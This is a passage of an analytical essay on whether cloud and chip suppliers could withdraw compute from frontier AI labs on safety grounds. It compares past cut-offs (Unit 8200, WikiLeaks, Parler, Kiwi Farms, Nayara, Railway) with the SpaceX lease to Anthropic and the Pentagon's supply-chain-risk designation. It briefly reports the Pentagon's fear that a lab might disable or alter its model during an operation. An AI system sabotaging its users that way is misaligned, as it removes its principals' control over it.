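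An AI lab with similar warning could save its data even more easily, because a trained model is far smaller than 8,000 terabytes. But a lab that lost a large training cluster would also have to find another one, whereas Unit 8200 mainly needed storage, which many companies sell.

### Departures, complaints and new controls

In May 2026, Alon Haimovich stepped down as head of Microsoft Israel after four years. The Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, linked his departure to an investigation by Microsoft's global management into the subsidiary's work for the ministry. Several senior people in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft put Microsoft France in charge of the Israeli office. Neither Haimovich nor Microsoft gave the investigation as the reason for his departure. The company said only that he was starting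 "a new professional path", according to ArcaMax.

JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel offices defense ties* reported that the ministry was expected to renew its main contracts with Microsoft later in 2026, probably on a smaller scale. Some of Israel's defence computing had already moved to Amazon and Google, so Microsoft lost business beyond the services it had turned off.

Human rights groups were also dissatisfied. On 7 May 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and two other groups sent Nadella and Smith a *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. They complained that Microsoft had not released the findings of Covington's completed review, despite promising to. They also asked Microsoft to suspend business relationships tied to serious abuses, EFF said.

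Microsoft published its final summary the following month. It repeated the findings of September 2025 in general terms and set out five follow-up steps:

1. Tighten the reviews that Microsoft carries out before signing contracts for national security work.
2. Re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodically review its acceptable use and national security policies as customers' projects and political conditions change.
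4. Give employees more guidance on what customers may do and when to raise a question with someone senior.
5. Give employees more ways to report concerns, including anonymously through a new "Trusted Technology Review".

The second step could matter more than it sounds, because an employee with a foreign security clearance may have a legal duty to keep a customer's secrets, even from head office. Microsoft has not said that this happened in Israel, but if it did, it would help explain why the first review found so little. Together, the steps should help Microsoft notice a problem earlier, but they don't set a threshold for cutting off the next customer or address whether a customer under investigation may move its data.

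On 7 December 2026, Ekō and the Dutch group The Rights Forum filed a second European complaint, asking the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over Al-Munasseq, an Israeli military app. Palestinians must install the app to get permission to travel for work, family visits or medical care, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. The groups say the app collects more personal data than it needs and shares that data with Israeli intelligence.

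The groups' evidence came from a whistleblower at Microsoft. Amnesty International examined it and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. It is up to the regulator to decide whether this breaks European law. But if the groups are right about what the app does, a form of mass surveillance was still running on Microsoft's Dutch servers more than a year after the company stopped hosting the phone recordings.

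### Landmark, half measure or threat to security

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, treats the cut-off as proof that private companies, not only governments, can use a "kill switch" on a state's surveillance. He thinks they sometimes should, because security agencies rarely restrain themselves after a disaster such as the attack of 7 October and courts tend to defer to them in wartime, so a technology company may be the only outside check left. IHRB thought this was perhaps the first time since the start of the war that a major US technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army.

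Many of the campaigners who had asked for action thought the suspension was far too little. EFF called it "long overdue" and said it must not end there. In a joint letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), leading rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli military and government bodies. A group of international lawyers later warned Microsoft that it could face civil and criminal liability for the services it continued to provide, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

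These critics have a good point about consistency. Microsoft says it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, yet it acted only on the one archive that journalists had described. It could fairly reply that it had evidence only about that archive, but it lacked evidence about the others largely because of its own rule against opening customers' files.

Some Israeli commentators had the opposite worry. Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, wrote that the move raised questions about the army's dependence on American technology companies and its ability to operate in Gaza. If the intelligence officers were right that the recordings had helped to stop attacks, losing access to them could lead to deaths. The officials' claim that the army had lost nothing weakens this argument, although the al-Muhtadi case gives it some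 support. But if the cut-off did little harm to Israeli security, it probably also did little to protect Palestinians from surveillance.

Berger shares part of the security concern. He argues that a company hosting a security agency's data must be extremely careful before cutting off access, and should not end lawful and justified programmes. He also asks where Microsoft would stop, because if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting the data, the same objection might apply to a unit that writes its reports in Word or runs its computers on Windows. He suggests clear public policies, and thinks US lawmakers could consider giving the government a say in such decisions.

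Berger also predicts that security agencies will avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that laws in European countries could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but the unit stored its recordings in the cloud anyway. One source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that it would have been significantly cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers and processors.

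## What do other cut-offs by technology suppliers show?

Amazon dropped WikiLeaks as a customer ten years before it dropped Parler. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Attackers tried to knock its website offline with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site with so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. WikiLeaks moved to AWS, which could absorb the traffic. On 30 November, staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon about the site, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. The staff also called on other hosting companies to boycott WikiLeaks. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December.

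Amazon denied that the inquiry had prompted its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service, partly by publishing documents it had no rights to, according to Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010). *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reported that WikiLeaks replied, "It is one thing to be cowardly. Another to lie about it." Amazon's point about rights was weak, because US government documents carry no copyright in the United States. The timing also makes it hard to believe that the senator's staff had no influence. By 4 December WikiLeaks was on its third server in quick succession, according to exchange4media's *International* (2010), and it kept publishing the cables.

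NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, depended on Amazon even less. In its *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), Amnesty International traced attacks on the phones of journalists and activists to servers that NSO used, including some on Amazon's CloudFront service. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, found the method sound in its *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware*. Amnesty told Amazon about its findings in May 2021, according to The Wire, and in July Amazon confirmed that it had shut down the accounts involved. Amazon did not say how much notice NSO got, if any.

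NSO was also renting servers from DigitalOcean, Linode, OVHcloud and UpCloud. Data Center Dynamics cited a report that DigitalOcean and Linode had not stopped working with NSO, though Linode said it could not confirm that NSO was using its service. NSO may therefore have been able to replace Amazon immediately. Nobody appears to have shown that any government lost the use of Pegasus because Amazon cut NSO off.

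### Two suspensions that the supplier reversed

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European sanctions rather than any judgment of its own that Nayara was causing harm. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, and the European Union sanctioned the refiner on 18 July. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data. Nayara said it got no warning.

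Reports disagree about when Microsoft suspended Nayara's services. *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025), a Press Trust of India story in ThePrint, gives 28 July. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, in Outlook Business, cites Reuters' sources, whose account implies 22 July. The earlier date is more likely, since a Delhi court was already dealing with Nayara's lawsuit on the 28th.

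Nayara hired an Indian company, Rediff, to provide email. Employees could then write to each other, but Rediff could not recover the old messages and files on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, shortly before the court hearing, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend Nayara. Nayara did have to cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

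The German software company SAP withheld its services for much longer. On 24 July 2025 it stopped supporting the business software that Nayara had installed, so Nayara no longer received patches, licence keys for new hardware or help from SAP's experts. SAP's Indian subsidiary argued that it belonged to a European group and would risk criminal penalties in Germany if it continued. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (2025), Justice Amit Bansal declined in September 2025 to order the subsidiary to resume support before it had filed a reply. A year later the Delhi High Court ordered SAP to restore the services. It found, on a first view of the evidence, that the suspension breached the contract, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026).

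Nayara won a court order after almost 14 months. It was on a sanctions list, but SAP did not accuse it of breaking its contract. Parler, which had admitted breaking its contract, got no order, although the two courts apply different law. A lab whose training runs were dangerous but broke no term in its contract would be closer to Nayara's position.

Google Cloud suspended Railway by mistake. Railway hosts other companies' software and has more than three million users, according to *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026). On 19 May 2026 an automated process at Google suspended Railway's main account, along with many other customers' accounts, and nobody warned Railway first. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says the company found the cause at 22:19 and had access to its account again by 22:29. But the outage lasted about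 eight hours, because the disks, machines and network connections had to recover separately and Railway then had to restart its own systems in stages.

Railway also ran customers' software on its own hardware and on AWS. Those machines kept working, but the directory used to route incoming traffic to them was on Google Cloud. When copies of the directory later expired, everything became unreachable. A lab that spreads its work over several clouds could have the same weakness if its coordinating software runs on only one of them.

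Railway lost business even though the outage was short. One customer told InfoQ (2026) that it had made an "emergency migration" to Microsoft's Azure, though it also blamed earlier problems. Railway now plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry its customers' traffic.

### Kiwi Farms: a forum cut in half

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members collect personal information about people and harass them, especially transgender people, disabled people and feminists. Some victims have killed themselves. On 5 August 2022 a member sent Canadian police a false report that the transgender activist Clara Sorrenti had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. On 22 August she launched a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

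Cloudflare protected the forum Kiwi Farms against DDoS attacks but did not host it. A controversial site can hardly survive without such protection. On 31 August, Cloudflare defended serving such customers, arguing that withdrawing protection would let criminals decide by force which sites stay online. Three days later it blocked the forum, citing "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". In Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the police were moving too slowly and denied that the campaign against the forum had directly caused the decision. He warned against treating the decision as a precedent and said the forum would probably find other suppliers. The forum's operator said he had received only "a vague suspension notice", according to Initial Charge (2022).

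The operator switched to DDoS-Guard, which had also protected Parler's holding page. DDoS-Guard dropped him on 5 September, and a third company, DiamWall, dropped him on 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September, and again from 23 to 29 October after some of the internet's backbone networks refused to carry its traffic. It then came back through other networks and stayed up.

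Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the effect. They had been copying the forum's public pages for years, which gave them 10.1 million posts by 59,160 people, going back to January 2013. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from a rival forum called Lolcow Farm, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. They used daily estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb for visits to the forum's six web addresses. They checked those estimates against 19 million traffic records they had collected themselves, and found that Similarweb undercounted visits but followed the trend well (a correlation of 0.83).

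They then compared the days before 3 September with the days after it, from July to December 2022, using a measure called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

A is the level of activity on a randomly chosen day after Cloudflare's decision, and B is the level on a randomly chosen day before it. δ is 1 if every later day was busier than every earlier day, and −1 if every later day was quieter than every earlier day.

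For posts on the forum, δ was −0.89, which means that the later day had fewer posts in about 19 out of 20 pairs of days. It was −0.86 for visits and 0.94 for messages on Telegram, where members moved while the forum was down. Lolcow Farm, a rival forum, showed no significant change, so there was no sign that members had moved there. Most returned from Telegram as soon as Kiwi Farms was back.

Delta measures how consistently the later days were quieter, but not how much quieter they were. Once the forum was stable again, posts, active users and visits were all at about half their earlier level. Cloudflare's withdrawal, the first, had little effect by itself. Posts fell by about 20% after it and much further after DDoS-Guard's. Cloudflare's announcement also drew attention to the forum. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and for about two weeks newcomers' posts scored at least twice as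 high as usual for toxicity.

About half of the most active members left, as did 87% of the casual ones. The 87% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted everyone who had ever posted before September 2022, including people who had lost interest in 2016. The fall in daily posts doesn't have this problem, and it is hard to explain by anything else because the forum had been growing steadily until then. But Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment offline, so nobody knows whether half as many posts meant fewer victims.

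The pressure on suppliers did not last. The campaign peaked at nearly 900 tweets a day in August and had almost stopped within weeks. By mid-January 2023, according to the operator of Kiwi Farms, none of the big backbone networks was still blocking him. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how he bought his own servers and wrote his own defence against DDoS attacks. When Cloudflare had a worldwide outage on 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and X went down but Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen still thinks such withdrawals can work, because most sites lack the skill or determination to do what this operator did.

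### Seven cases side by side

| Customer | Reason given | What the supplier withdrew | Notice | Time to a replacement | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 (Amazon) | Breach of terms | Hosting | None known | Three days at most | Kept publishing |
| Parler, 2021 (Amazon) | Violent posts | All services | About a day | 35 days | Returned much smaller |
| NSO Group, 2021 (Amazon) | Hacking | Servers and accounts | Unknown | Perhaps none, as it had other hosts | No known interruption |
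| Kiwi Farms, 2022 (Cloudflare) | Threat to life | Protection from attack | None, according to its operator | Within days, but eight weeks until stable | Online, with about half the activity at the end of 2022 |
| Nayara, 2025 (Microsoft) | EU sanctions | Email, messaging, data | None, according to Nayara | Days for email, never for its data | Microsoft restored everything in about eight days |
| Unit 8200, 2025 (Microsoft) | Mass surveillance | Some storage and AI services | About a week | Reportedly moved its recordings beforehand | Recordings reportedly with another provider |
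| Railway, 2026 (Google) | Mistake | Everything on Google Cloud | None | Not needed | Running again after about eight hours |

None of these cut-offs put the customer out of business for good. Parler and Kiwi Farms suffered the longest disruption and the clearest lasting loss, and in both cases several suppliers refused to serve them within days of each other. Neither joint refusal lasted, and Kiwi Farms recovered as the backbone networks gave up blocking it. Lieberman's staff had asked companies to refuse service to WikiLeaks too, but enough of them ignored the request for it to keep operating.

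A cut-off also does more harm when the service is scarce. This effect is hard to separate from that of joint refusal, because even an ordinary service becomes scarce for a customer whom nearly everyone refuses. Kiwi Farms replaced Cloudflare's protection almost at once, but losing the backbone networks, of which there are only about 15 of the largest kind, took it offline for a week. However, a supplier of something scarce may also be more reluctant to withdraw it. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates, gave Kiwi Farms three days to find another issuer for its dark-web site. Someone pointed out that only two companies in the world issued certificates for such sites, and Harica postponed the decision the next day.

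The effect also depends on whether the customer needs the scarce service every day. Only SAP could issue patches for its software. Yet two months after SAP stopped, Nayara's business was recovering thanks to workarounds and help from the Indian government, according to Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025). If a chip designer stopped supporting chips a lab already used, the damage might be similarly slow.

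The cases give less support to the idea that poor customers suffer most. Parler had wealthy backers, but its site was hard to move and was down for five weeks. Kiwi Farms had far less money, but it had a competent engineer in charge and only about seven terabytes of content to move. Technical skill and a portable system seem to have mattered more than money, at least for websites. A frontier lab has excellent engineers, but it cannot do its work on a few second-hand servers.

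### The cases nobody hears about

Seven cases are too few to settle any of this, and they are not a random sample. People know about them because the customer was notorious, complained in public or sued. Google's automated process suspended many other accounts on the same night as Railway's, but only Railway's suspension is well known.

Refusals that get little publicity may be far more common than well-known ones. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers banned Kiwi Farms, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its payments. According to Vu and colleagues, none of this reduced the forum's overall activity. Without the events of 2022, few people would have heard of those bans, and a list of known cut-offs that left them out would make cut-offs look more effective than they are.

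The known cases probably understate how often suppliers can stop a weak customer or change its behaviour. A small site that loses its host and never returns doesn't sue anyone or attract researchers. When Kiwi Farms lost its suppliers, the site of a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand went offline too, because it happened to use the same hosting company, and nobody published a study of what became of the group. A private warning that makes a customer change its behaviour also leaves no public trace.

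These cases may also overstate how willing suppliers are to act, because nobody can count the times that managers considered dropping a customer and decided against it, perhaps to keep the revenue. The temptation to do that would be strongest with a frontier lab.

Most of the targets were tiny compared with a frontier lab. The exceptions were Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the Israeli military. Microsoft restored Nayara's services in about a week and disabled only part of what it sold to the military. SAP came closest to cutting off a customer of that size and keeping it cut off, and said European law left it no choice.

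## Has anyone threatened a frontier lab's computing supply?

Two people publicly threatened Anthropic's compute in 2026. In February, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Anthropic's biggest compute suppliers. In May, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had just leased Anthropic a data centre, wrote that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Anthropic is not known to have lost any compute either time, so neither episode is a case of a supplier reducing a frontier lab's compute on safety grounds. None of the earlier cut-offs, from WikiLeaks to Railway, involved a frontier lab.

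### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

SpaceX and Anthropic announced their lease on 6 May, three months after Musk had called Anthropic "evil". The lease covered Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built it in 2024 to train the chatbot Grok. SpaceX had since moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1, while Anthropic had more users than it could serve.

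Musk explained the change in posts on X, which *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. He said he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic the week before and was impressed by their efforts to make its model, Claude, good for humanity. He wrote that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" but could "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI harmed humanity. The press release did not contain this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

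Two weeks later, SpaceX described the contract in its filing to go public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, for capacity in both Colossus data centres. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same terms. Because of the agreement's initial periods, SpaceX probably could not leave without a reason before early 2027. The passage of the filing that Willison (2026) quotes does not mention harm to humanity.

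### An exit that needs no reason

Even if the contract contains Musk's condition, SpaceX would have trouble using it. SpaceX would have to show that Claude had done something that "harms humanity", which could mean anything from bad medical advice to a pandemic. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts. Anthropic could then sue, and argue that a competitor had invented the harm to get its chips back. The condition also covers only what the AI has already done, so a lab would not trigger it by training a model it might not be able to control.

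With the 90-day exit, SpaceX would not have to prove anything or give a reason, and a judge would have little to examine except whether it had sent the notice properly. Amazon could drop Parler at once because Parler was in breach of contract, but SpaceX could use this exit even if the lab had fully complied with its contract.

But 90 days is a long time in an emergency. Anthropic could copy its models elsewhere in a small fraction of that time and keep using the machines while it looked for replacements. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that the lab would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. A harm clause would therefore add something useful mainly if it let SpaceX switch the machines off immediately.

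The exit right also isn't tied to safety. SpaceX could use it to get more compute for Grok, to demand a higher price, or because Musk had fallen out with Anthropic again. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years, and attributed the remaining risk mostly to Musk's habit of changing his mind. Developers who used Grok had just experienced a similar change of plan. The night before the lease became public, xAI told them it would retire eight models on 15 May, including some they had only recently built products on.

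### What SpaceX would give up

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. If SpaceX dropped Anthropic, it would lose more revenue each week than Microsoft could have earned from Unit 8200 in a year, even on a generous estimate.

Most of the money is probably profit, because SpaceX has already built the data centres and mainly has to pay for electricity and a small staff. Before the filing came out, Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that the lease would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. The actual payments are far higher. If SpaceX keeps a similar share of them as profit, ending the lease would cost it around $10 billion a year. It would also hurt SpaceX's attempt to present itself to investors as a fourth hyperscaler, since other customers would wonder whether SpaceX might drop them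 too.

SpaceX could reduce the loss by finding another tenant or using some of the machines for Grok. Google has also bought capacity from it, according to Willison's update of 11 June. "He's not going to want multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle," Chkaiban said of Musk. However, another developer of frontier models would then be using the chips, so recovering more of the loss this way would reduce the safety benefit of SpaceX's exit.

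Musk's concern may have had more effect before he signed, because a supplier has the most leverage over a lab that is desperate for compute and has no contract yet. Musk says he agreed to the lease only after looking into Anthropic's safety work, though he also had 220,000 chips that needed a use. He has not said publicly what he checked or what would have made him refuse.

### Hegseth's order to military contractors

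US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used in warfare without human control, and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

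Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats from that meeting. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth might label the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. The threats seem to conflict, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

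Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Renting out servers and selling chips are commercial activities, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that the order as written would stop Anthropic from working with partners such as Amazon. He called a ban that broad "a death blow". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan, called it "attempted corporate murder".

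The order was dangerous to Anthropic because of what it required other companies to do. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hardly have mattered by comparison. The Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025, and by February 2026 the lab's revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

### The formal notice was much narrower

On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth dated the day before. The letter relied on section 3252, a law Congress first passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage by hostile states and similar enemies. Legally, the letter barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor.

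The letter covered what Anthropic sells to the Pentagon, whereas Hegseth's post also covered what other companies sell to Anthropic. Under the letter, a defence contractor could not build Claude into a military command system, but Amazon could still rent Anthropic a data centre. Amodei also read the letter as applying only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

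In court, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. But he never withdrew the post, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, had warned contractors on 2 March in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that the ban seemed to go beyond the law but that the Pentagon "could" enforce it informally. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could stop giving new work, without explanation, to a cloud company that kept serving Anthropic.

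### Who left and who stayed

Lockheed Martin said that it would follow the president's direction and look for other AI providers. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single one. Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Unlike Lockheed, which was a customer, Microsoft was selling Anthropic compute and had a contract and a stake in the company to lose.

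Amazon and Google stayed too, and both still have long-term agreements with Anthropic. It is unclear whether Nvidia changed anything, but much of its hardware reaches Anthropic through cloud companies, so it could have stopped selling to the lab directly without shutting down any machine already in use. SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon, signed its lease about ten weeks after Hegseth's post, when a court had already blocked the order.

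Customers were more nervous, and over a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the order meant for them. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the order. The court's account of the damage does not mention any cloud or chip company that reduced its supply.

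In 2010, Amazon dropped WikiLeaks a day after a senator's staff asked about it. Hegseth's order was much more forceful, yet it does not seem to have led any large compute supplier to cut off Anthropic. WikiLeaks was a small customer whose loss hardly mattered to Amazon, while Anthropic was one of the world's biggest cloud customers. Anthropic's suppliers also owned part of it, and their lawyers could see that the order had no legal basis. The threat was also brief. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Hegseth's post.

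### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to an exclusion under that law, so Anthropic had to fight two cases at once.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive (the majority's reading) |
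| Decided by | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won |
| Status | In effect when the second ruling came | In effect, though Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She called the ban on commercial activity a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government eventually accepted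 that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

Other evidence cast further doubt on whether the fear was sincere. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*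 (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the judges. They reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

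Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and ban its use in defence work. The ruling did not revive the ban on all commercial activity, so compute suppliers remain free to serve Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the government three times since 2018.

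### The same lever, pulled against caution

Along with its insults, the Pentagon made a reasonable argument. It said the military must be able to use technology for every lawful purpose, and that a company should not be able to put itself into the chain of command by limiting how soldiers use the technology. Elected governments decide how to fight wars, and few people would want a software firm to overrule them.

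But the Pentagon could have bought its AI from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its supplier. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend the agreement. Once the Pentagon had a replacement, banning all business with Anthropic could do little except punish the company.

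In this case, a government tried to make suppliers abandon a lab because the lab had kept two safety restrictions. If the attempt had worked, the lab's compute might well have gone to competitors that had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. People who want cloud companies to police AI labs usually picture a careful supplier restraining a reckless lab, but any arrangement that makes compute easier to withdraw would also make this kind of pressure easier to apply.

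A no-fault exit is particularly open to such abuse. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic runs for years, so Microsoft would probably have needed a legal reason to obey Hegseth, but SpaceX will soon not need one. An official could phone a supplier in SpaceX's position, which could then give 90 days' notice and call it a business decision. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cited, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing companies into dropping a client to punish the client's speech. But the lab would have to prove that the call took place. Anthropic could prove Hegseth's order much more easily because he had announced it publicly.

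The constitutional protection may also be narrower than Lin's ruling suggests. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On that view, the protection covers a lab's public arguments for limits on its model but does not extend to insisting on those limits in a contract.

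The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could also discourage suppliers from withdrawing compute even when they have good reason to. If a company is a risk because it might deny the Pentagon the use of a product, even openly and with the best intentions, then a cloud company that promises to cut off dangerous customers looks risky too. A cloud company can shut down its own servers, whereas Anthropic could not shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft has already disabled services to an allied army's intelligence unit. Nobody has applied the law to a cloud provider this way, and the full court may reject the majority's reading. Until it does, a cloud company with large military contracts has a reason to keep quiet about any plan to cut off an AI lab.

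## Could a supplier tell when to cut off a lab, and would it?

Musk said SpaceX could take its chips back from a lab whose AI harmed people. To act before anyone was harmed, a supplier would have to find out the lab was doing something dangerous. Cloud companies know a lot about what happens on their machines, but little of it shows whether a model is safe.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies keep records so that they can send bills and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of several large and small providers and interviewed commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. They found roughly this:

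| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
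| Code, training data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

These records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer has done. If N chips can each perform P operations a second, and run for T seconds at a fraction U of their full speed, the total is:

C = N × P × U × T

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed (U = 0.4) for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A provider that doesn't know U can set it to 1, which gives an upper limit of about 8 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest training run the customer could have done on those machines.

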